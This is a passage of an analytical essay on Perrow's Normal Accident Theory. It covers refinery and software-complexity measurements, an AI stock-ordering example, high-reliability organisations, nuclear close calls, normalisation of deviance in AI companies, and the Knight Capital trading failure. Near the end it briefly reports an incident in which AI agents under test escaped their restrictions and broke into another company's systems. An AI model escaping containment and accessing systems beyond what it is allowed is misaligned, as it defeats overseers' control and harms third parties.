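A system's position on the chart also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the system, and so does the classification of an accident. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give this freedom to choose as one reason the theory may be impossible to disprove.

Suppose the oxygen supply to a hospital ward fails. The ward is tightly coupled to the supply because patients on ventilators cannot wait. If we treat the whole hospital as the system, staff may be able to bring cylinders or move patients to another ward. A regional health system has more options, such as sending ambulances elsewhere and postponing operations. Coupling therefore looks looser when the system is defined more broadly. Complexity may also increase, because the larger system includes more suppliers, computer systems and departments whose connections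 few people know.

A system's place on the chart also depends on the time scale. A hospital may be unable to replace an absent anaesthetist within the hour but easily find one by next week, which makes it tightly coupled over hours but loosely coupled over weeks. Two people who disagree about a placement may have different boundaries or periods in mind.

### Wolf's refineries

Researchers rarely tested Perrow's theory in the years after 1984, according to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) identifies only one earlier attempt to turn the theory's terms into measurements, Frederick Wolf's 2000 doctoral thesis on oil refineries.

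Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf measured complexity as the greatest number of different states the refinery could be in. For example, ten gauges that can each read low, normal or high have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and an eleventh triples the total to 177,147. Wolf judged coupling by the type of process, counting continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch processes because continuous processes run in a fixed order with little slack.

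Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. This supports Perrow's theory, but not conclusively. A larger refinery has a higher count of possible states, but it also has more parts that can leak. Releases and fires can also be component failure accidents, whereas Perrow used complexity to explain system accidents.

*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) included a refinery's available resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling. Across 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, resource availability was related to the incidence of accidental releases (*p* = 0.01). If there were no real relationship, a result at least this strong would occur in about 1 in 100 samples. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.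 If so, two refineries with identical equipment can have different positions on the chart.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* reports on a sample of the same size from the same years, and allows for differences in complexity and coupling. Resource availability was related to both releases and the rate of recorded injuries, but capital spending on health, safety and the environment was related to neither. Spare staff and time may matter more than safety equipment. Refineries with bad records may also spend more in response, which would hide any benefit of the spending. Neither study was an experiment, so refineries with more resources may have been safer for some other reason, such as better management.

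### Sammarco's light controller

Sammarco, an engineer who worked on mine safety for the US government, wanted a measure of complexity that designers could use before anyone wrote the software. Computerised mining machines had sometimes moved unexpectedly, in some cases injuring or killing people. Between 1995 and 2001, there were 11 computer-related mining incidents on record in the United States and 71 in Australia.

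Sammarco's method represents a system's written requirements as a graph in which each point is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. Fifteen measures of the graph stand for three of Perrow's traits: interconnection, common-mode connections and multiple controls. One measure is the number of independent paths through the graph, which equals the number of arrows minus the number of points plus two. A chain of four points has three arrows, so it has 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 path. Four points with seven arrows have five paths. Other measures count the arrows leaving a point, which are a sign of common-mode connections, or the arrows entering it, which are a sign of several controls acting together.

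To find out whether such numbers matter to users, Sammarco recruited 32 volunteers to operate a simulated office lighting system, which used sensors to adjust the lights to the daylight and to whether the room was occupied. Each volunteer worked through three scenarios with a simpler and a more complex version, and the order of the versions varied between groups. After each scenario, the volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how predictable and usable the system was and how easily they could observe its state. Observers who did not know the purpose of the research also took notes, which counted towards the scores. Sammarco discarded the data from four volunteers whose almost perfect ratings conflicted with the observers' notes.

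The more complex version scored worse on all three outcomes. In the first scenario, these were the median ratings:

| Outcome | Simpler version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 4.38 | 2.42 |
| Observability | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Usability | 4.67 | 3.75 |

Five of the 15 measures correlated with the outcomes, at strengths from 0.27 to 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The measure with the strongest correlation was a count of independent paths around individual critical variables.

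The experiment shows that people find a system harder to predict when its requirements have more interconnections, but it recorded opinions rather than accidents. Sammarco cautions that the measures cannot predict outcomes and may not apply to other systems or to less technical users. The complex version was also worse on several measures, so the experiment cannot show which of them confused people. All three traits are part of what Perrow calls complexity, so the experiment did not measure coupling.

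Neither Wolf nor Sammarco studied AI. Sammarco's method would be hard to apply to it, because a model's behaviour comes mainly from its training data rather than from written requirements that an analyst could turn into a graph.

### Definitions based on what a system must do

*Complexity and Coupling* (Homay, 2025) takes another approach, intended for industrial control systems. Homay complains that engineers define both terms by physical features, such as the number of parts or lines of code, and so reach different answers. Homay proposes using the engineer Nam Suh's definitions, which start from functional requirements, the separate things a system has to achieve. Design parameters are the features engineers choose to meet those requirements.

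Complexity is then the uncertainty about whether the system will meet a requirement within a stated tolerance. If *P* is the probability that it will, the complexity in bits is

*I* = log₂(1/*P*).

A design that always succeeds has a complexity of zero, however many parts it contains. One that succeeds half the time has a complexity of 1 bit, and one that succeeds an eighth of the time has 3 bits. If a design has several independent requirements, its complexity is the sum of the bits for each.

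A design is coupled when changing one design parameter affects several requirements. Homay's example is a tap, which has to control the water's flow and temperature. If the tap has separate hot and cold knobs, turning either knob changes both flow and temperature, so the design is coupled. A tap with one control for flow and another for temperature is uncoupled. When Homay asked more than 100 software engineers about the two taps, over 80 per cent wrongly called the one with hot and cold knobs uncoupled. They were probably thinking of the physical parts, since a plumber can replace one knob without touching the other.

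In another of Homay's examples, a tank has to mix milk and keep it at the right level and temperature. If one pump both drained and mixed the milk, the design would be coupled. Homay also describes an intermediate case, in which some parameters affect several requirements but engineers can still meet every requirement by setting the parameters in the right order.

These definitions almost reverse Perrow's terms. The injection pumps at Three Mile Island affected both the core and the pressurizer. Homay would call this coupling, while Perrow lists such interacting controls under complexity. A very strict deadline is a sign of tight coupling for Perrow, but for Homay it raises complexity, because a narrower tolerance makes success less likely.

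Homay's definitions also leave out whether people can understand a failure and how long they have to respond. Under these definitions, a plant with many hidden interactions would have zero complexity as long as it kept meeting its requirements. Someone installing AI can still use the tap test to check whether one new component now affects several jobs that used to be separate.

### How far measurement answers the charge of vagueness

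In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins complains that Perrow's concepts are "ill-defined" and leave it seriously unclear what the theory covers. Hopkins's other objections concern whether the theory is right.

The measures partly address this complaint. Two people who apply Sammarco's formula to the same graph get the same number, and Wolf's index lets analysts rank refineries without relying on impressions. Homay's definitions give clear results once the requirements and tolerances are fixed.

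But a graph of written requirements contains only the connections that someone wrote down, and Perrow was most concerned with those that nobody had thought of. No diagram of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have shown an arrow from the oil tank to the engine room. The measures also lack a common scale for comparing a refinery with a school, and they do not settle where an analyst should draw a system's boundary. Hopkins's complaint therefore still holds for comparisons between whole sectors. It has less force for comparisons of one system before and after a change, because the boundary and the criteria can stay the same.

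### A procedure for analysing a change

Perrow drew his chart in 1984, so his placements cannot show what present-day AI has changed. An analyst who wants to know whether an AI tool has moved a particular system can work through five steps:

1. Fix the boundary, the time scale and the harm to be avoided.
2. List the steps of the work before and after the change, including who or what checks each one.
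3. Score each of Perrow's traits before and after. Here, 0 means loose or linear, 2 means tight or complex, and 1 lies in between.
4. Find the fastest path from a plausible fault to the harm, and compare it with the time people need to notice the fault and correct it.
5. Record which scores and times are uncertain, and what would settle them.

A hypothetical food shop sells ten cartons of long-life milk an hour and is open for ten hours every day. The system is the shop and its wholesaler, the time scale is a week, and the harm is running out of milk.

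At first, the manager counts the cartons each Monday evening and orders 700. They arrive on Wednesday morning, when the shop still has 200. The owner then installs a model, trained on past sales, that uses the till records to calculate how much the shop needs and sends an order every hour. A van from a nearby depot delivers each order three hours later. The owner keeps only 40 cartons in stock and turns most of the stockroom into a café.

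| Trait | Before | After | Reason for the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coupling** | | | |
| Delay | 0 | 1 | The shop can miss one hourly order, but not many in a row. |
| Order of steps | 1 | 1 | A stock figure must still come before an order. |
| Number of methods | 0 | 1 | Staff can still order by phone but rarely practise it. |
| Slack | 0 | 1 | The manager no longer sets time aside for ordering. |
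| Buffers | 0 | 2 | The reserve has fallen from two days' sales to four hours'. |
| Substitutes | 0 | 0 | A local dairy still delivers fresh milk separately. |
| **Complexity** | | | |
| Closeness of unrelated parts | 0 | 0 | The change has put no new hazards side by side. |
| Common-mode connections | 0 | 2 | Orders for every product depend on the till records. |
| Unfamiliar feedback | 0 | 0–2 | An empty shelf sells nothing, which the model may read as low demand. |
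| Interacting controls | 0 | 1 | A price cut on one product may change the forecast for another. |
| Indirect information | 0 | 2 | The software calculates the stock and misses theft and breakages. |
| Poorly understood processes | 0 | 1 | The manager cannot see why the model chose an amount. |

Adding up the scores would give a false impression of precision, because a 2 is not twice as bad as a 1, and one missing buffer can matter more than several small changes elsewhere. The table shows that the shop has moved up and to the right on the chart, but not how far.

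The fastest path shows more clearly how much the change matters. Suppose that under the old arrangement the manager writes 70 instead of 700. Wednesday's delivery brings the stock to 270 cartons, enough for 27 opening hours. If an emergency delivery takes ten opening hours, someone has 17 opening hours after the short delivery to notice the mistake and phone the wholesaler.

Suppose that, under the new arrangement, a special offer makes the till record milk with the wrong code. The model receives no record of milk sales, so it stops ordering milk. Earlier orders keep arriving for three hours, so nothing looks wrong. Then the deliveries stop, and the remaining 40 cartons last four hours. A replacement takes three hours to arrive, so staff have one hour after the first missed delivery to notice and phone in an order.

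The owner tightened the coupling by cutting the stock, not by ordering hourly, though the software made the cut attractive. If the owner had installed the same software but kept a reserve of 200 cartons, the stock would have lasted 20 hours after the first missed delivery. With three hours allowed for a replacement, staff would again have had 17 hours to act. Frequent orders even help with brief mistakes, because the next order can correct the last one, while a mistake in a weekly order affects the whole week.

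Some of the other changes are not due to AI either. A fixed rule that topped the stock up to 40 cartons would depend on the same till records and fail in the same way when the code was wrong. The trained model introduces the interacting forecasts, the amounts nobody can explain and the possible feedback from empty shelves.

That feedback is scored as a range because the owner does not know whether the model allows for empty shelves. The supplier may know, or the owner could test it by taking one product off sale for a day. The one-hour margin assumes that staff notice the first missed delivery, which they may not on a busy afternoon. A second person should score the traits independently, because any disagreement would show where the evidence is weak.

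A wider boundary would change the result again. If the system is the whole town, customers who find no milk can walk to the next shop, and the failure barely matters. But if every shop in town uses the same ordering service and has cut its stock in the same way, a fault in that service could empty all their shelves on the same afternoon.

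## Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems will have some system accidents however hard people try to prevent them. His argument has five premises:

1. Small failures always occur, because no design, device or person is perfect.
2. In a complex system, nobody can foresee every way in which small failures might combine.
3. Tight coupling leaves too little time to understand an unforeseen combination before it spreads.
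4. Extra safety devices add parts and connections, which create new combinations.
5. Complexity calls for people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling calls for central control, and no organisation can fully provide both.

If all five hold, more care can make system accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow stresses that "normal" is "not a statement of frequency".

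### What "inevitable" means

Perrow thought system accidents were rare. According to the *Book Review*, American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year, though Perrow's 1981 article gives 2,000. He estimated that 10 per cent of the reports described accidents and that 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents. With 3,000 reports, his estimates imply about 300 accidents a year, including 15 to 30 system accidents. As far as the reviewer knew, accidents at American nuclear plants had hurt very few people, all of them workers there. So disasters at nuclear plants may be avoidable even if system accidents are inevitable.

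Suppose that the chance of a disaster is *p* in each reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. If *p* stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in *N* reactor-years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

A hundred reactors that each run for 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years.

| Chance of a disaster per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years |
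|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% |

As long as *p* stays above zero, a disaster becomes almost certain given enough time. This is true of any lasting hazard, including a dam with only linear interactions, so it doesn't support Perrow's theory. His distinctive claim is that complexity and tight coupling keep *p* above some minimum that training and better equipment cannot remove. Whether a disaster is likely in practice depends on how high that minimum is. At 1 in 100,000, these hundred reactors would probably finish their working lives without one.

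### Small failures and their combinations

There is strong evidence that small failures always occur. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, they expected one or two to be in the wrong position at times for no good reason. The *Book Review* retells several of Perrow's examples from other plants. In 1980, a janitor's shirt caught on a circuit breaker in Virginia and shut down a reactor. In 1978, an operator in California dropped a light bulb into a control panel, and the short circuit disabled sensors that the crew needed.

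Such failures continued long after Perrow wrote. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded 14 "near-misses" in 2012, meaning events that raised the chance of a core meltdown at least tenfold. Over three years, 40 of the country's 104 reactors had at least one near-miss.

Most combinations of a system's parts are harmless, but no one can test them all to find the exceptions. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, not counting combinations that include pumps, gauges and people.

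However, people can often prevent harm without foreseeing what might cause it. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's designers provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship could sink. Engineers can also remove a hazard, such as by replacing a dangerous material with a safe one, so that no combination of failures can release the dangerous material. Perrow's premise about unforeseen combinations is correct, but it shows only that some failures will surprise people, not that those failures must do serious harm.

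The argument that such accidents are inevitable also depends on tight coupling, because safeguards help only if people have time to use them. Perrow's premise about time fits Three Mile Island, where the crew had minutes to interpret misleading readings, but it does not hold equally in every plant. Perrow notes in his 1981 article that the steam generators in this type of reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two rival designs. The time available depended partly on the manufacturer's choices, so another manufacturer could choose differently.

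### Why spare devices can add risk

Engineers often protect a system through redundancy, which means providing more than one device or person for the same job. Suppose a safety device fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when a plant needs it. If two such devices fail independently, both fail on only 1 occasion in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as a maintenance error, also disables every device on 1 occasion in 1,000, the chance that both fail rises to about 11 in 10,000. Adding a third device reduces the chance that all of them fail only to about 10 in 10,000. If the third device has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the harm it is meant to prevent on such an occasion, adding it makes the plant less safe.

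Shared causes of this kind do occur. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after mechanics fitted new plugs in each without sealing rings. A spare can also fail for an unrelated reason without anyone noticing. At Indian Point, near New York City, two pumps should have kept water out of the reactor building. In 1980, one had a blown fuse and the other a stuck float. Staff assumed the warning light was faulty, and about 100,000 gallons of water collected, covering the lowest nine feet of the reactor vessel.

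Redundancy can also encourage people to take risks. NASA managers approved the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a backup rubber seal, or O-ring. The first seal's failure led the backup to fail, and all seven astronauts died. The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, a review of a book about nuclear weapons accidents, calls this general difficulty "the problem of redundancy problem".

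Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's case against redundancy but reply that he treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Many other methods add no complexity, and some reduce it. If two plugs have different shapes, for example, nobody can connect them to the wrong sockets. Their reply seems right, because Perrow's premise about safety devices holds for spares and add-on protection but not for simpler designs.

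### Central control and local judgement

Perrow thought that the organisations running these systems also face contradictory demands. In a tightly coupled plant, an operator's action can quickly affect parts that other people control, so engineers need to work out the consequences beforehand and write procedures for everyone to follow. In a complex plant, failures will sometimes combine in ways no procedure covers, and operators then have to investigate and act on their own judgement. The *Book Review* reports Perrow's conclusion that, one way or another, we must expect all nuclear plants to be "badly run".

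Three researchers at the University of California, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study apparent exceptions in 1984, the year Perrow's book appeared. They looked at American air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. All three used hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, and became the first examples of what researchers call high-reliability organisations.

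Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported that flying from aircraft carriers took place under the most extreme and least stable conditions of anything they had studied. The crews were young and turnover was high, so each ship largely had to rebuild its organisation about every 18 months. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that no one, on or off the ship, could know the content and sequence of every task needed to fly the aircraft safely.

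Rochlin and colleagues found that daily work on the ship was flexible, despite its steep formal hierarchy. They had expected the crew to follow strict rules and constant formal orders. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people shared control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and a senior officer watched over them. The group also found that people in air traffic control worked differently in busy periods, with constant extra oversight.

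Karl Weick and others later summarised the habits of such organisations. Their members worry about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from mistakes, and defer to whoever has the relevant experience. If these habits explain the good records, Perrow was wrong to think that no organisation can combine central control with local judgement. A ship can keep a formal chain of command and still let people depart from it in situations they have trained for.

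Carrier flying has become much safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. The figures are not adjusted for the number of flights, but a drop in flights alone probably could not explain a fall of more than 99 per cent. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from organisational habits and how much from better aircraft and ships.

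### Whether the reliable organisations are really exceptions

Dulac and colleagues object that air traffic control and peacetime carriers are not tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft well apart, divide the airspace into sectors and limit how aircraft pass between them. A carrier's officers can delay a landing, divert an aircraft or cancel flying in bad weather. If these systems are loosely coupled, their good safety records support Perrow's argument.

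Dulac and colleagues also deny that these systems are complex. They quote La Porte and Paula Consolini, who wrote that people in high-reliability organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. This objection is weaker, because a crew may understand its equipment thoroughly and still be unable to follow everything that thousands of people are doing with it. Rochlin and colleagues described an aircraft carrier in this way.

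The sailor's power to abort a landing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Leveson and colleagues note that the sailor can only call off a landing, which is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic around the ship. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Local judgement works best when people have a safe action they can take without knowing what is happening elsewhere. The crew at Three Mile Island had no such action. Cutting back the injected water seemed safe to them only because they did not know that the core was in danger of being uncovered.

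The research design also limits the conclusions. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they could not show whether other organisations with the same habits had bad records. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, a later review of the research, they also studied only parts of larger organisations. On aircraft carriers, for example, they studied flight operations, which are essential to a carrier's missions, but the crew also has to navigate, handle weapons and feed 6,000 people.

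The researchers also visited the carriers in peacetime, when the main goal was to launch and land aircraft safely, so safety and performance rarely conflicted. Most companies exist to produce something else and may have to give up some output for safety. More recently, *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* found a gap between the theory and practice even in air traffic control.

The carrier studies therefore show that organisation can make dangerous work much safer, but they do not show this for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, the only kind Perrow's conclusion covers.

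### Sagan and the nuclear weapons records

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan put the two theories to a harder test, using the history of US nuclear weapons. The armed forces had discipline, money and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents, so if good organisation can prevent accidents anywhere, it should have done so there.

The records contain a long series of close calls. In *The limits of safety*, Sagan describes false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that made pilots and radar operators believe the United States was under nuclear attack. In another case, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's bombs.

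Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes a case from the same crisis. When the alert began, a long-range missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a routine test launch. Staff fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles at the base, then launched the test missile on schedule. Each action followed a plan, but Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the test for an attack.

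The B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 was a backup for an early-warning radar. It was circling there so that its crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. It was also carrying four nuclear bombs. If one had exploded near the radar, commanders in the United States could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would have in a real attack. There was no nuclear explosion, but the crash contaminated the area with plutonium. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the next day.

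Sagan concluded that the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). He also found that cover-ups and internal politics had limited what the armed forces learned from these events. This is a difficulty for high-reliability theory, which relies on organisations learning from near misses.

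Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014) applies Perrow's theory to the systems that control the alert and launch of nuclear weapons. Podvig (2014) complains that people often apply Perrow's terms to any sufficiently complicated system, but thinks they fit nuclear command and control.

Still, as Leveson and colleagues point out, the same records could be evidence either of luck or of defences that worked. They note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how many safeguards were left each time and how likely they were to fail, which is rarely clear from a record of close calls. Sagan's evidence shows that careful organisations keep having dangerous surprises, but not that one of these surprises must eventually end in catastrophe.

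### Safety as constraints on the whole system

Dulac and colleagues think that both schools are too narrow because they trace accidents to components that fail. Making components more reliable or adding spares is the natural remedy for such failures, but the Mars Polar Lander crashed although neither its legs nor its software had malfunctioned. When the legs unfolded during descent, the movement produced brief false signals, as engineers expected. The software treated these signals as evidence that the spacecraft had landed, as its specification required, and shut off the engines.

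Decisions can combine in the same way. Before a ferry accident at Zeebrugge in Belgium, different people had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the person who made it, but nobody saw how the decisions affected one another.

Leveson and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. A system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that produces its full output every day while poisoning its neighbours is reliable but unsafe. Operators who break a dangerous rule to prevent an accident are unreliable by this definition, but they make the plant safer.

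Their alternative is to start from the losses people want to avoid and turn them into constraints, which are conditions the system must never violate. Designers, managers, operators and regulators then share the work of enforcing them. For the Mars lander, making the legs and the software more reliable would not have helped. One constraint might be that the engines must keep running until the spacecraft is on the ground. An engineer starting from this constraint would ask what could shut the engines off too early, and might require a second sign of landing, such as an altitude reading.

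This approach weakens the case for inevitability because a system usually has far fewer kinds of serious loss than combinations of events that could cause them. An analyst may be able to list most of the losses even when there are too many combinations to list. The approach also treats complexity and coupling as design choices, so Leveson and colleagues conclude that accidents are not inherently normal in any industry.

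The approach does not remove every surprise, since people can still overlook a hazard or misunderstand a constraint. An organisation may also accept the risk for the sake of efficiency. Even so, Perrow's conclusion is too strong as a claim about whole industries. It is more convincing about a particular plant whose owners will not or cannot change the features that make it complex and tightly coupled.

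### Management failures and Perrow's narrower claim

In 1999, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, is wrong in some crucial respects and is of little use for policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he challenges the theory's main example. He argues that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain Three Mile Island and many other disasters. He adds that this explanation clears the operators of blame just as well as Perrow's does.

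Perrow's 1981 article itself contains good evidence for this view. At least 11 relief valves of the same kind had failed before the accident. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another power company, had also described in detail how operators might cut back the injection pumps while the core was losing water. The NRC received his report in November 1977. Babcock and Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

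Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Before an accident, they are among thousands of other reports, most of which lead to nothing. The manager whose office held up the company's internal warning insisted that communication had not failed and that the matter had ranked below new safety requirements from the NRC. Perrow adds that each plant was tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to the others, so news of one plant's problems spread slowly. He doubts that faster communication would help, because it would bury everyone in warnings.

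This explains why sensible people did not act, but it does not fully answer Hopkins, because an engineer had foreseen the dangerous combination more than a year before the accident. Three Mile Island seems to have been both kinds of accident. The crew faced an interaction they could not understand in time, and the industry had missed a realistic chance to prepare them for it.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) narrowed his definition of a normal accident to one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but failures still interact and cascade. This definition excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. An earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima, and its owner, TEPCO, admitted in November 2012 that it had ignored warnings of both dangers, evaded regulations, trained workers poorly and failed to prepare for emergencies. Perrow concluded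 that complexity and coupling had "aided" the disaster but had not caused it. He took the same view of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

This narrower definition makes the claim of inevitability easier to defend but much harder to test, because after most disasters investigators can find someone who did not try hard enough. Even Three Mile Island might not meet the definition. The narrower definition also weakens the support from Perrow's forecasts. In 1984 he predicted a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed in 1986, but by his own account its cause was not the one his theory describes.

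Complexity and coupling can still matter a great deal in accidents with ordinary causes. A failure may begin because of poor management, then spread as far as it does because there is too little time and slack to stop it. This more modest claim has more evidence, including Wolf's refinery studies, than the claim that such accidents are inevitable.

### Gradual acceptance of deviations

If most disasters involve poor management, we need to explain why competent people manage badly. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed one answer after studying the *Challenger* disaster. In what she called the normalisation of deviance, people who are neither reckless nor dishonest can come to treat breaking a safety standard as normal after they have done it enough times without anything bad happening.

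Engineers had recorded hot-gas damage to the O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. Because those flights returned safely, managers came to see the damage as acceptable. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers who objected had to prove that launching was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. According to the *Book Review*, managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers and technicians put it at about 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even with a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent, so the record could not show that the managers were right.

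It is not always obvious when accepting a known problem has become dangerous. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers at any one time, each allowing flight despite an unresolved problem. Some were probably reasonable, since waiting for complete knowledge of an uncertain technology would have stopped the programme.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The paper identifies four causes of drift and finds signs of each:

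- Competition puts pressure on staff to treat safety work as a delay.
- Companies take uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will also be safe.
- Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- Companies write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety tests.

The paper compares this last practice with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. The flight-control software relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not override it in time.

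This is a rival to Perrow's explanation because it locates the danger in how an organisation changes over time, while Perrow locates it in how the technology fits together. If Perrow is right, even a careful company that never relaxes its standards will eventually have system accidents, but if drift is the main cause, it could avoid most of them. The remedies also differ. The paper recommends independent safety teams with the power to stop a release, which would not in themselves make an AI system less complex or less tightly coupled. Both explanations can be true, and the paper calls its own reading of Three Mile Island "complementary" to Perrow's.

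The evidence about AI companies is still thin. The paper cites an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious failure of containment, but it does not by itself show that staff had gradually come to accept unsafe practices. The three historical cases are also limited as evidence. They all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations come to accept unsafe practices without a disaster following.

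The paper concedes that the signs it finds could also come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drifting standards, it proposes examining how companies revise their published safety policies. If companies are learning, the revisions should follow new information about safety, but if standards are drifting, the revisions should follow competitive events and make the policies more permissive.

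## How AI removes time, slack and substitutes

AI could reduce the time and slack that help people stop a failure from spreading. It can carry out decisions before anyone checks them, and managers may be tempted to cut staff when it saves labour. It can also leave people out of practice at doing the work, and produce more than reviewers have time to read. But people can also use AI to gain time, slack and substitutes, so each effect depends partly on how an organisation uses it.

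### Actions that outrun the checks

When work passes from one person to the next, each may notice a mistake, and the time they take acts as a buffer even if nobody planned it. An AI agent that reads a request, changes a record and places an order removes that buffer. A mistake may be no more likely than before, but people have less time to catch it.

The best-documented case of a system running too fast for people to control predates modern AI. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trades. Knight later settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, without admitting or denying most of the findings. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and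 sent them to exchanges.

The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped this function once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-off switch. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching that server switched on the old function, which kept trading after the orders were complete. The program made over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second.

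Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Just after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool did not display the limit, could not stop orders and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too.

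The speed of the trading would have mattered much less if the checks had been equally fast. The SEC noted that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Knight also left people to stop this automated trading, even though one of its trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit.

Automatic checks work well when someone can say in advance what an error looks like, such as buying more shares than the customer ordered. It is harder to design checks that catch an AI agent's plausible but wrong replies, because there may be no simple total to compare them with. Knight's program followed fixed rules, so the case is evidence about speed, not about how often AI makes mistakes.

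### Savings that leave no slack

When a tool saves time, managers can leave that time free, ask for more work or employ fewer people. Only the first choice adds slack. The other two may leave staff as busy as before and also dependent on the tool.

There is good evidence that companies often use the gain to produce more. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* reports on a talk about how often Amazon's software teams release code. Teams that changed their habits to suit AI agents slowed down at first, then reached a median fourfold improvement. Dozens of teams now release code at least ten times faster than in 2025. The speaker gave no further details of the study, so it is unclear how much each release is checked.

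Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would reduce the number of employees it needed. Roytburg also cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the firm ActivTrak, which found that after workers adopted AI tools, the time they spent on e-mail and messaging more than doubled, while uninterrupted time for concentrated work fell by 9 per cent. Uninterrupted time is a form of slack because people can use it to investigate something odd before it becomes urgent.

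Staff cuts can also remove knowledge that nobody wrote down. *Is Everything Broken?*, a post on the blog Rands in Repose by someone who has run large online services, argues that this happened when companies laid people off based on their hopes for AI. The author is certain of this but offers no data.

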